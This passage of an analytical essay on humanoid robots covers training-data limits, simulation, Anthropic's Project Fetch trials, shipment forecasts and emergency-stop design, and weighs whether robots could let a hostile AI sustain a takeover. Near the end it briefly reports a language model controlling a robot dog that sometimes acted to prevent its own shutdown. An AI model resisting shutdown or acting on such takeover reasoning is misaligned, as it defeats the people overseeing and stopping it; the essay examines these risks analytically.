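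It's also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg thinks it needs more, because movement is more complicated than text. But a four-year-old can pick up a cup after only four years of learning. Children start with very capable bodies and whatever evolution has built into their brains, but they still show that some way of learning needs far less than 100,000 years of experience. Nobody knows how soon researchers will find it.

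### Where the data could come from

Teleoperation is the most direct source of data. The operator often controls the robot with a matching pair of arms or a virtual-reality headset, while a computer records the camera footage and the position of every joint. The data are accurate, but eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data. An operator working 2,000 hours a year would record a little under a quarter of a year of data, so 100,000 operators with a robot each would need more than four years to close the gap.

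Companies seem willing to spend on collecting training data. Georg Stieler, an analyst who advises industrial firms in China, told reporters that 50 to 70 per cent of one year's output of humanoids could end up in "data factories", where robots record training data and do no productive work for paying customers, according to Allwork.Space. If he is right, humanoid makers still need a lot of data.

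Video of people is much more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, though only some shows hands at work. But it is hard to recover the exact three-dimensional movements of fingers and objects from a flat picture, and Goldberg doesn't expect computer vision to solve this in the foreseeable future. Even a perfect solution would leave out the forces that Brooks considers important.

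Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. He has a financial interest in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. In four years, those machines have sorted more than 100 million parcels and produced 22 years of data. If that means 22 years of running time, each machine handles about 520 parcels an hour. Goldberg says they drop a few an hour, which makes the success rate about 99 per cent.

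Ambi's 22 years of data are also far more than the one year Goldberg gives for the largest general collection, but they do little to close the gap because they all come from the same job. Sorting parcels, even 100 million of them, doesn't teach a robot to work on a fuse box. Goldberg hopes companies can move from each job to a related one, as Ambi did from sorting parcels to stacking them. He wants them to combine learning with conventional engineering so that the robots are reliable enough for customers to buy in the meantime. This seems sensible, but it's a slow route to a robot that can repair things.

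Data alone may not be enough. Bram Vanderborght, a Belgian roboticist, does not expect a "ChatGPT moment" in which humanoids become universal assistants overnight. He thinks progress needs better sensors and motors as well as better AI.

Simulation is the cheapest source of training data, because a computer can run huge numbers of virtual robots at once without breaking any. It has worked extremely well for teaching robots to control their legs.

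### Why robots could run before they could open a door

The winning robot at the first half marathon for humanoids, held in Beijing in April 2025, took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later the winner took 50 minutes 26 seconds, and Asfour notes that the human world record is 57 minutes 20 seconds. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), published in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that a robot has run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt ever did. The best robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds.

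Robot hands have improved much more slowly than robot running, partly because running is simpler to simulate. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything." A simulator needs a good model of the robot's body but only a rough one of the ground. Developers can reward a virtual robot for staying upright and moving forward, let it fall many times, and then transfer what it has learned to a real machine. *Evolution of humanoid locomotion control*, by Gu, Shi and colleagues, describes how the field moved from hand-built mathematical models to reinforcement learning in large-scale simulations of this kind.

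Objects react when a robot touches them. A pillow squashes, the contents of a bag of crisps shift, and a glass of water slips if the grip is slightly wrong. To simulate this, a computer has to model friction and tiny deformations accurately at every point of contact. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. A robot can therefore be excellent at handling objects in simulation and fail with real ones. This surprises people because they can pick up a cup without effort but need years of training to run a fast half marathon. Moravec's paradox is roboticists' name for this mismatch between what is easy for people and what is easy for robots.

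Robots' public feats mostly test the easier half of the problem. A race tests motors, batteries, cooling and balance over a known course, while a dance routine tests balance and timing. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that viewers assume a robot that dances like a person can do whatever else a dancer could do. In some demonstrations, people control the robots remotely, as they almost certainly did when Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in 2024.

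Walking isn't a solved problem either. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), a reporter asked Hurst whether Digit could handle any staircase or doorway, and he answered, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, said much the same about Atlas.

Parcel sorting is closer to useful work because it involves hands. In a video from May 2026, a human worker sorted more parcels than a team of Figure's robots, which had to stop to recharge, according to Leodex's *Figure's humanoid robots impress in demos, but years from replacing workers*. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said it was the last time a human would win. He could well be right about this contest, but it measures speed at one repeated movement in a place set up for it, and specialised machines with no legs, such as Ambi's, already do that job.

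### Learning to use hands by copying

Most attempts to give robots general manual skill now rely on vision-language-action models. Training usually begins with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so that it can recognise a sock and has some idea of what "inside out" means. The developers then add recordings from teleoperated robots. Each recorded moment has three parts: what the cameras and joint sensors registered, *o*; the instruction, *l*; and the movement the operator made next, *a*. The network proposes its own movement, π(*o*, *l*), and in the simplest version the training program adjusts the network to make the average of

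(*a* − π(*o*, *l*))²

as small as possible. Over a great many examples, the network's movements come to resemble the operator's.

The simple version averages the operators' movements, so if half of them reach round a cup to the left and half to the right, the robot reaches straight into the cup. Many recent models therefore learn a range of plausible movements and pick one. A harder problem to fix is that good operators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. A robot that drifts slightly off course can end up in a position that nobody demonstrated, where its next prediction is less accurate.

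The recordings also limit what the robot can learn. Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes at length, noted in 2025 that operators mostly couldn't feel forces at the robot's wrists and could do little more with its fingers than open and close them. He guessed that this gave an accuracy of one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding a towel, which is partly why so many robot videos show laundry.

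In September 2025 Holson published a list of 15 chores that he thought would challenge the best robots, though most would be trivial for an eight-year-old. The list included peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Brooks cited it as evidence of how far humanoids had to go. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robot had done ten of the chores.

This was much faster than Holson had expected, and it should make people cautious about predicting which everyday tasks robots won't do soon. But the company trained the robot separately for each chore, using 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, to teach it to turn a sock inside out. The robot succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts, and on almost all the chores it took four to ten times as long as a person.

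A robot that has to repair whatever breaks can't have eight hours of practice at each fault beforehand, so its success on things it hasn't trained for matters more. Understanding AI's survey of the field in September 2026 suggests that progress depends on what has changed:

- **A new place.** Pete Florence, who runs the start-up Generalist, says that coping with a different background is basically solved, at least for his company. In March 2026 its robot put a phone into its box and took it out again in a busy exhibition hall where it had never trained. Other roboticists were impressed, because a change of lighting used to be enough to defeat such demonstrations.
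- **A new object.** Florence himself doubts whether a robot that had learned to pack a backpack with a zip could manage one with buckles. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, a robot from the company Galbot needed about five minutes of extra training for every new product. It took around 40 seconds to move each box, although Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast.
- **A new task.** In August Generalist said that its latest model could learn a task from one human demonstration. Skild AI made a similar claim in September, for tasks of up to ten minutes and from a single video.

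The one-demonstration results may be the most important of 2026. If they hold up, the number of demonstrations needed per task has fallen from hundreds to one, and Goldberg's calculation begins to look irrelevant. But they are company announcements, and Understanding AI gives no success rates for them. Even if they hold up, the robots would still need a demonstration for each task. The 52 per cent figure comes from chores the robot had trained on, so it doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar work.

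Success rates matter because real jobs consist of many small tasks in a row. The table shows the chance of finishing a job without a failure if every task is equally hard and the robot gets one attempt at each.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

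A robot that notices its mistakes can do much better by trying again. With five attempts at each step, even the 52 per cent robot would complete a step about 97 per cent of the time. But it can't retry after dropping the glass, and it needs to remember what it has already done. Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes by keeping a text summary of what it has seen. Theophile Gervet of the robotics start-up Genesis AI expects the developers of general AI models to supply the longer planning. Understanding AI questions whether planning can be separated from physical control, because people often change their plans in response to what they discover with their hands.

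In January 2026 Holson published a list of harder tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announcement that anyone had done any of them.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic has tested how well its general model, Claude, can write programs for a robot (*Project Fetch*, 2025). In August 2025 it randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude and the other had only the internet.

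The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to drive it. Finally, they had to make the robot find the ball and bring it back by itself.

Claude helped most with connecting to the machine, which is harder than it sounds because the internet offers several methods and some wrong advice. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method after reading false information, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. That team was faster at a couple of tasks, including writing the driving program, although the other team's program was easier to use. Overall, the team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about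 half as long.

The robot also nearly walked into the opposing team. Someone had told it to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

Before that experiment, an earlier Claude model had failed to do the job alone because it couldn't work out how to connect to the robot. By June 2026 a newer version, Claude Opus 4.7, could. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave it the programming tasks three times. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved each command, but gave no other help.

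| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Time for all five timed tasks | Did not finish | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot brought the ball back by itself | No | No | No |

Anthropic hadn't specifically tried to improve Claude at robotics. Claude improved so much in under a year because it got better at programming in general. The comparison is only slightly unfair to the people. Two teams on one day are a tiny sample, and the team without Claude normally used it every day and felt lost without it, but no plausible correction for this would remove a nineteenfold difference in speed.

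Opus 4.7 failed to get the ball home, the task in which the robot had to move something other than itself. It could move the robot behind the ball and line it up, but it knocked the ball back with too little control. People using a handset managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and correct their next push. A researcher with more experience of robots wrote a working program, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could too with more time and better tools.

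None of the tasks tested low-level motor control. The manufacturer's software kept the robot on its feet throughout, and Claude only told it where to go. Project Fetch is therefore weak evidence about dexterity, but better evidence about how quickly an AI agent could start using unfamiliar machinery. That speed matters more to the argument that such agents could act through existing equipment. Working out how to operate an unfamiliar robot used to take an intruder hours, but it may now take minutes if the robot is simple and undefended.

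### Hurting people is easier than replacing them

A robot doesn't need dexterity to injure someone. A 70 kg humanoid running at the average speed of the 2026 half-marathon winner, about 25 km/h, would have roughly 1,700 joules of kinetic energy, nearly three times what it releases by falling over. Robots have therefore advanced fastest in the skills that make them dangerous to people nearby, but these skills are of little use for staying in power after a takeover.

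A takeover would mainly need machines that can do repairs to last without human labour, because much of the routine work in power stations and chip factories is already automated. Suppose a cooling pump fails at a power station. Somebody has to work out why, reach it through a space not designed for robots, free a rusted bolt, judge by feel whether the new seal is sitting properly, and test the pump before restarting it. The job might take all day, and the next fault will be different. Such repairs combine nearly everything robots do worst: long tasks, unfamiliar objects and careful use of force. A mistake could also damage equipment that takes months to replace.

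The robots would also need cooling breaks and repairs. Understanding AI reports that Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for between five and 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down. At Agility, several Digit robots that had been in use for a while began to collapse whenever they crouched. Engineers eventually found that a circuit board in the leg was bending slightly over thousands of steps, until crouching pulled a cable loose. Without people, robots would have to find faults like this themselves, and the robots doing the inspections might have the same fault.

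New robot technology has also tended to spread slowly. Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technique reach working robots within ten years of its first laboratory demonstration. If that pattern holds, most techniques in widespread use in 2031 would have worked in a laboratory by 2021. Self-driving cars are the usual precedent. In 2015, the head of Google's project hoped that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. A decade later, the project's successor, Waymo, was operating in 11 cities.

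Driverless cars are an imperfect precedent because they had to satisfy regulators, insurers and passengers, and an AI system that had already seized power would not. It could accept broken robots and injured bystanders, and it could rebuild power stations to suit clumsy grippers, as shippers adopted soft packaging that suction cups can lift. It might also keep some people to do repairs. And if AI systems became much better than people at research, they might learn to simulate touch and friction sooner than Brooks or Goldberg expects, since neither is forecasting a world where millions of AI systems work on robotics without rest.

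Even with better research, people would still have to manufacture durable fingers, cover them with sensors, and test whether they can free a rusted bolt. Asfour expects robots to do maintenance work no earlier than 2045. Even if that estimate is a decade too late, the date would still fall after 2031.

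## The industry's timelines and the number of robots shipped

David Reger, the head of Neura Robotics, said in August 2026 that robots would take over every physical task in two to five years, with "no exceptions", according to Tom's Guide. Taken literally, that includes repairs such as the one to the cooling pump with the rusted bolt. His range ends in August 2031, long before 2045 and just inside the near term.

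Other executives give longer timelines or predict how many robots there will be. On 1 September 2026 Elon Musk told a meeting of G20 ministers by video link that in ten years there would be "well over a billion humanoid robots" (Gomez, *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*, 2026). In November 2025 Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told a reporter at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that robots would need five to ten years to reach people's homes. He added that walking had become "the easy step" and that the hard part still lay ahead (Davies and Kroet, *Robots could reach our homes within 10 years, says Boston Dynamics CEO*).

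| Forecast | Who made it | When, and to whom | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots take over every physical task | David Reger, Neura | August 2026, Bloomberg | 2028–2031 |
| Robots start to reach homes | Robert Playter, Boston Dynamics | November 2025, Euronews | 2030–2035 |
| Well over a billion humanoids | Elon Musk, Tesla | September 2026, G20 ministers | 2036 |
| Tesla delivers Optimus to other companies | Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2026, investors | Around the end of 2027 |

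Musk's two forecasts, made seven weeks apart, sound quite different. On the October call, he told investors that Tesla would need at least a year to reach about 20,000 robots a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. He also warned them not to expect large sales in 2027, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

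The difference suits the audiences, because investors can soon compare a promise about 2027 with the company's accounts, while few ministers will check a forecast for 2036. But Musk has given investors huge forecasts too. In January 2025 he told them that Tesla hoped to increase Optimus output tenfold every year and might manage fivefold, and that at this pace 100 million robots a year wasn't many years away. The transcript is in Steiner (2025), *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*. If Tesla built the 10,000 robots it planned for 2025 and output then grew fivefold each year, it would pass 100 million a year in 2031.

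### Tesla's delivery dates

Nobody can check a forecast for 2036 yet, but Musk has made many for earlier dates. When he showed a prototype of Optimus in 2022, he said people could probably buy one "within three to five years" (Fortune, 2022), which means by autumn 2027. In April 2024 he expected the robots to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and to reach other companies in 2025. Three months later he moved both dates back by a year (Morris, *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*, 2024).

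Musk made his most specific promise on the January 2025 call. Tesla planned internally to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. Musk doubted it would build them all, but he expected several thousand and was "confident" that they would be doing useful things by December. Nearly eight months into the year, Tesla had built only a few hundred, according to Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025), citing The Information. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla's factories weren't using Optimus "in a material way" and that the robots were there mostly to learn, according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026). Vogt's *Tesla-Aktie* (2026) reports that Tesla then missed its own end-of-March deadline for showing the third version of the robot.

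Tesla has met one deadline. In January 2026 it planned to start production before the end of the year, and in October it announced that the first production-quality robots had left the line in Fremont, California. It gave no output figure, as 易 points out.

In the two and a half years between April 2024 and October 2026, Musk's date for delivering Tesla's robots to other companies moved from 2025 to around the end of 2027, so it receded about as fast as time passed. If Reger's forecast slipped at the same rate, robots that can do every physical task would still be two to five years away in 2031. Neura is a different company, though, and Reger's forecast may prove more accurate than Musk's.

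In January, Musk wrote that early production would be "agonizingly slow" because the product had so many new parts, but would eventually become "insanely fast", according to Fortune (2026). Factories often do speed up like this, but his explanation fits any slow start, including one that never gets faster. It also covers only manufacturing, and by October the problems Musk listed included the robot's AI and the risk that the robot would wear out after a month of use.

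Analysts, by contrast, have underestimated how many robots China would ship. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that the country would ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It later doubled the forecast to 28,000, then raised it to 50,000 in June, according to a news report on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). UBTECH, one of the larger Chinese makers, raised its target for factory robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Tesla's record is therefore a good reason to distrust its own dates, but it doesn't represent the whole industry.

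### Counting the robots

Even the number of robots sold so far is uncertain. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000 humanoids for 2025, according to TechNode, while its rival IDC counted about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure between the two.

Omdia and IDC agree about the biggest maker, the Chinese company AgiBot, which Omdia credits with 5,168 robots and IDC with about 5,200. They seem to disagree about the other makers. Omdia credits Unitree with 4,200 robots, but Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500. If IDC accepted Unitree's figure, that explains about a quarter of the gap between the two totals. The rest must then come from smaller makers, which account for about 3,600 robots in Omdia's total and would account for about 7,300 in IDC's.

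Small makers are hard to count, and research firms don't agree on which machines to include. Some of Galbot's robots, for example, have two arms but roll on wheels. Only 1,300 of AgiBot's robots in 2025 were full-size, according to IDC, so a research firm that left out the small ones would report a much lower total. Totals also depend on whether a firm counts robots when they ship or, as Counterpoint did for 2025, when they are installed.

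Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ in the same way. Smart Analytics Global put shipments at about 19,100 (TechNode, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry body claimed China alone had shipped more than 40,000, which would be more than Counterpoint counted worldwide in nine months. The industry body has an interest in reporting a large number, but it may also be counting machines that the others leave out.

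ITHome (2026) reported in December that Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000 robots for the year by the end of September, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Meeting Counterpoint's earlier forecast of over 50,000 for 2026 would require about 12,000 more in the last quarter. Meeting the higher forecast of 60,000 that TechNode reported would require about 22,000.

The firms disagree even more about growth. Shipments rose 3.7-fold from the first half of 2025 according to Smart Analytics Global, nearly fourfold according to Counterpoint and 5.3-fold according to IDC. They agree that Chinese makers dominate. The American companies Tesla and Figure, which make the boldest promises in English, each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia's figures in Fortune (2026).

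### What people buy them for

Most humanoids don't do the kind of work executives talk about. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. About 19 per cent guided or served visitors. Another 13 per cent went to factories and 5 per cent to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots.

TechNode reports a very different split, with industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent, up from about half the year before. The two splits may not conflict. A robot that a company rents out to dance at a shopping centre is in commercial use, and Counterpoint would list it under entertainment. IDC's (2026) figures for 2025 are closer to Counterpoint's, with more than 85 per cent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

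Most of the growth in the third quarter came from public-facing uses. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year. UBTECH's share of shipments rose from 4.4 to 19.8 per cent, helped by a new range of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. ITHome reports that factories and warehouses were mostly still running trials. Counterpoint expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. It has also forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will account for 72 per cent of installations in 2027, about four times the share that factories and warehouses had in early 2026.

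A thousand robots in theme parks matter a good deal for deployment harm, because they are heavy and walk among families. They matter very little for a takeover, because robots that can wave and give directions can't mend a generator, however many are shipped.

Some new robots will add to the totals without doing any work. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots to practise tasks in its "Optimus Academy", because it has no fleet at work to supply training data. On the 2026 forecasts, this would be between a sixth and two-fifths of a year's world shipments.

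Revenue is also still small. IDC put 2025 revenue from humanoids at about $440 million, or roughly $24,000 per robot. Investors had valued Figure alone at about 90 times that total revenue. Such a valuation makes sense only if humanoids are about to become far more useful and common, which gives the head of a robot company a strong reason to say they are.

### From 60,000 a year to a million robots, or a billion

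TechNode's report gives a forecast of 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030. If shipments grow by the same factor *g* each year, then

60,000 × *g*⁴ = 500,000,

which makes *g* about 1.7. Adding up the five years gives about 1.1 million robots.

Musk's billion needs a different sum, because he was talking about how many robots there will be and not about one year's output. Suppose that makers start from the same 60,000 in 2026, build a billion robots over the ten years from 2027 to 2036, and that none of them wears out. Then

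60,000 × (*g* + *g*² + … + *g*¹⁰) = 1,000,000,000,

and *g* is about 2.5.

| Robots shipped in | Growth of 1.7 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 102,000 | 151,000 |
| 2028 | 173,000 | 379,000 |
| 2029 | 294,000 | 952,000 |
| 2030 | 500,000 | 2.4 million |
| 2031 | 850,000 | 6 million |
| Total, 2026–2031 | 2 million | 9.9 million |
| 2036 | 12 million | 602 million |

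Growth of 2.5 times is conceivable in a single year, since Counterpoint expects shipments to triple in 2026, but it would be hard to sustain for ten years. A company that makes 5,000 robots can triple its output by renting another building, which wouldn't be enough for one that makes 200 million. Sixty per cent of Musk's billion robots would have to be made in the last year, so a one-year delay would leave the world with about 400 million.

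Analysts forecast far fewer shipments. In September 2026, IDC raised its forecast for shipments in 2030 to more than 750,000, from 510,000 in April, which would bring the total for 2026 to 2030 to about 1.5 million. Omdia expects about 2.6 million shipments in 2035, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). On the path to a billion robots, shipments in 2035 would be about 240 million, more than 90 times as many. Even if makers shipped 2.6 million every year from 2027 to 2036, the total would be only 26 million. Noetra, a Japanese company with government backing, has a very ambitious plan to put more than 10 million humanoids to work by 2040, though it is modest compared with Musk's.

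Forecasts for China have recently been too low, so these may be too. But the choice of forecast matters less before the end of 2031 than it first appears. On the slower path, there would be about 2 million humanoids by then, or one for every 4,000 people. On Musk's, there would be about 10 million, or one for every 800. That is only 1 per cent of the billion he forecasts, so even if he is right, nearly all of them would arrive after the near term.

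All these totals count robots shipped, including any that don't work. If a humanoid lasted only two years, about 800,000 of the 1.1 million in the first example would still be running at the end of 2030.

The earlier example of robots building more robots also starts with a million robots, but those robots can do every job from mining to making chips. The forecasts don't assume robots that capable. If a million humanoids greeted visitors and carried boxes, people would still do nearly all the work of building the next million.

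### Ten thousand new parts

Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of just under 2 million a year. Making 600 million robots in 2036 would take about 300 companies that each made as many units as Tesla. A car weighs perhaps 25 times as much as a 70 kg humanoid, though, so by weight the robots would match about 24 million cars, or about 12 times Tesla's annual output. That would be an enormous industry, but raw material doesn't seem likely to run short first.

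Factory capacity could run short sooner. Tesla designed its Fremont line for a million robots a year and plans a second line in Texas that would eventually make 10 million. Sixty plants of that size could build the number of robots Musk projects for 2036. The Texas plant was still under construction in July, and Tesla hoped to start production there in summer 2027, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk admet qu'Optimus est le produit le plus dur à fabriquer* (2026).

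The parts may be harder to get than the buildings. Clubic reports that Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, none of which existed before Tesla began the project. Musk told investors in July that Optimus would be harder to scale up than any other product Tesla had made. A car company can buy wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain," he said, according to a transcript on AllMind. He expects output to rise only as fast as the slowest of the 10,000 parts allows.

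Suppose each of the 10,000 parts has a 99.9 per cent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are ready is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 50 per cent chance of having every part, each would need a 99.993 per cent chance of being ready. Real factories do better than this because they keep spare stock and find second suppliers, and they improve with practice as the parts stop being new. But the calculation helps explain why Tesla could have most of a production line in place and still expect to need a year or more to bring it up to speed.

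The hand is the most difficult part, and it delays production as well as limiting what the robots can do. A Tesla engineer told investors in October that it was one of the hardest areas of the hardware and that some of the robot's custom gears weren't yet reliable enough, Lambert reports. Musk said that fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin can't heal.

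Chinese makers can get parts more easily. They can draw on suppliers that grew by making smartphones, according to Clubic, and China may control about 70 per cent of the world's supply of motors, actuators and sensors for humanoids. This probably explains part of their lead, but it doesn't remove every shortage. Epoch AI estimates that precision gears limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That matches the forecast for 2030 almost exactly, so today's supply could just about support the slower path until then. The path to a billion would need nearly twice that number of robots in 2029.

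Musk's pay depends partly on Tesla delivering a million Optimus robots within about a decade, Clubic reports. That is a thousandth of the number he gave the G20 ministers, though that number included robots from every maker.

### Skilled enough to sell, too clumsy to fear

The industry as a whole tells people that robots will soon do almost anything and that nobody needs to worry about them. Both claims can be true. People would lose control of skilled robots only if the robots acted against them, either through aims of their own or because an intruder had taken over, and people failed to stop them. Reger could believe that robots will do every physical task by 2031 and still think a takeover very unlikely, if he has good reason to expect them to obey.

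Predicting that robots will soon be skilled contradicts the claim that they pose little risk because they are clumsy. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of robots if they can do every physical task by the end of 2031, and no chance if they can't. Someone who thinks they have a 5 per cent chance of reaching that level should put the risk at 0.5 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure they will reach it should put the risk at 9 per cent, which is 18 times as high. The difference comes entirely from the product timeline, not from different views about what robots want or whether they have an off switch.

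Reger's timeline is awkward for anyone who relies on this argument because it covers "every physical task", with "no exceptions". Most useful robots, such as one that folds laundry perfectly, wouldn't change the risk of a takeover much. But "every physical task" includes repairing power stations, building chip factories and guarding prisoners, which a hostile AI system would otherwise still need people to do.

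It is hard to find one executive who makes both claims in their strongest form. Reger made the boldest promise about skill, but in the interview he didn't offer robots' clumsiness as reassurance. Playter said that robots aren't nearly as smart as people imagine, but his timeline for homes is long, and a robot could be useful in a kitchen without being able to run a power station. Davies and Kroet also quote him as saying that in the distant future robots would be "power tools" that amplify what people can do. That claim is about who is in charge, so if it is true, it could remain true however dexterous robots become.

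Jeff Cardenas of Apptronik and Amanda McMaster of Boston Dynamics both stress how limited robots are and how fast they are improving. Executives who argue this way would be more convincing if they said what will keep people safe once robots are no longer clumsy.

Musk doesn't fit the pattern. He expects huge numbers of robots soon, and he also thinks AI could soon destroy humanity. These forecasts are consistent, but his critics can fairly ask why he is building the robots.

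The double message comes mostly from different people talking to different audiences. Reger and Musk speak to investors, while Playter speaks to worried members of the public. The industry still benefits from both messages, because the promises attract money and the reassurances discourage strict rules. Politicians are best placed to notice, since executives bring them both. They could ask any company that wants support for robots arriving within five years to base its safety case on robots as skilled as it has promised, rather than those it sells today.

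Critics who distrust robot makers' safety claims may still cite Musk's prediction of a billion robots to show how close the danger is, but his dates don't become more reliable when used in a warning. A warning about humanoids before the end of 2031 should assume a few million machines, most of which will probably be much less capable than their makers promised.

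## Whether people could still switch the machines off

People may need to stop a few million humanoids in a hurry, even if the robots are clumsy. The common reassurance that people can always unplug a robot is broadly right about one robot with people nearby, although cutting the power to a robot with legs can itself hurt someone. It is less convincing for ten thousand robots that run the same software. A robot is also separate from the AI system that controls it, so switching off a humanoid does not stop a planner that runs on a server in another country and can carry on through other machines.

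### How an emergency stop works

While a factory robot runs, a small current holds its motors' power switches closed. Pressing the red emergency stop button interrupts the current, so the switches spring open and the motors lose power. The button stays down until someone resets it. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so many faults in the stop system stop the robot too.

Engineers keep the emergency-stop circuit separate from the learned software because nobody can check that software exhaustively and it may be what has failed. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for protections that work even when the AI model is mistaken, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. In a laboratory, a language model running a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown, and researchers at Google DeepMind traced similar behaviour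 in software tests to ambiguous instructions. A button wired straight to the motor supply would work whatever the cause of such behaviour, provided someone could reach it.

Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, told a trade show in 2025 that many humanoid robots lacked even a basic red stop button, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025). Her company had recently added one to its robot Digit, so she also had a product to promote.

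### Cutting the power makes it fall

An immediate power cut, called a category 0 stop, suits a robot arm bolted to the floor. A two-legged humanoid is dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only by constantly moving and correcting its balance. If it loses power mid-stride, it can't catch itself. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the stop button.

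The fall would also be quick. A rigid 1.8-metre pole that starts at a 5-degree lean hits the floor in about 1.3 seconds. A humanoid would probably buckle at the knees and fall differently, but a bystander would still have very little time to get clear.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of the company's Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over if communication with the controller failed. Treating a lost signal as an emergency is normally good engineering because it prevents a broken link from leaving a machine running unsupervised. But this approach assumes that a machine is safe without power.

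To stop its humanoid robot Digit without making it fall, Agility Robotics added an onboard safety controller and used a category 1 stop. As heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, this stop cuts power to the motors only after the robot has come to rest. The weakness is that until then, safety depends on the robot's legs and balance software, which may have caused the emergency. If a leg has broken, the robot will fall whichever stop it uses. Agility therefore kept these robots behind barriers.

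### A robot that sits down

Agility unveiled the robot's successor, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026 and intends it to work near people without a cage. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

Agility Robotics' Digit 5 responds differently depending on how close a person is. It moves aside or stands still for someone at a distance, and it can bend its legs and sit if the person comes very near, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* reports that it can also switch off its motors. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, compares the movement to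 cowering, but it is a programmed response and quite a sensible one, because a robot that is already sitting has much less far to fall when the power goes off.

The height matters because Digit 5 is heavy. Türkiye Gazetesi gives its weight as 129 kg, nearly twice that of the 70 kg humanoid whose fall released 620 joules. Digit 5 would release about 1,140 joules if its centre of mass also dropped 0.9 metres, and half as much if it dropped half as far.

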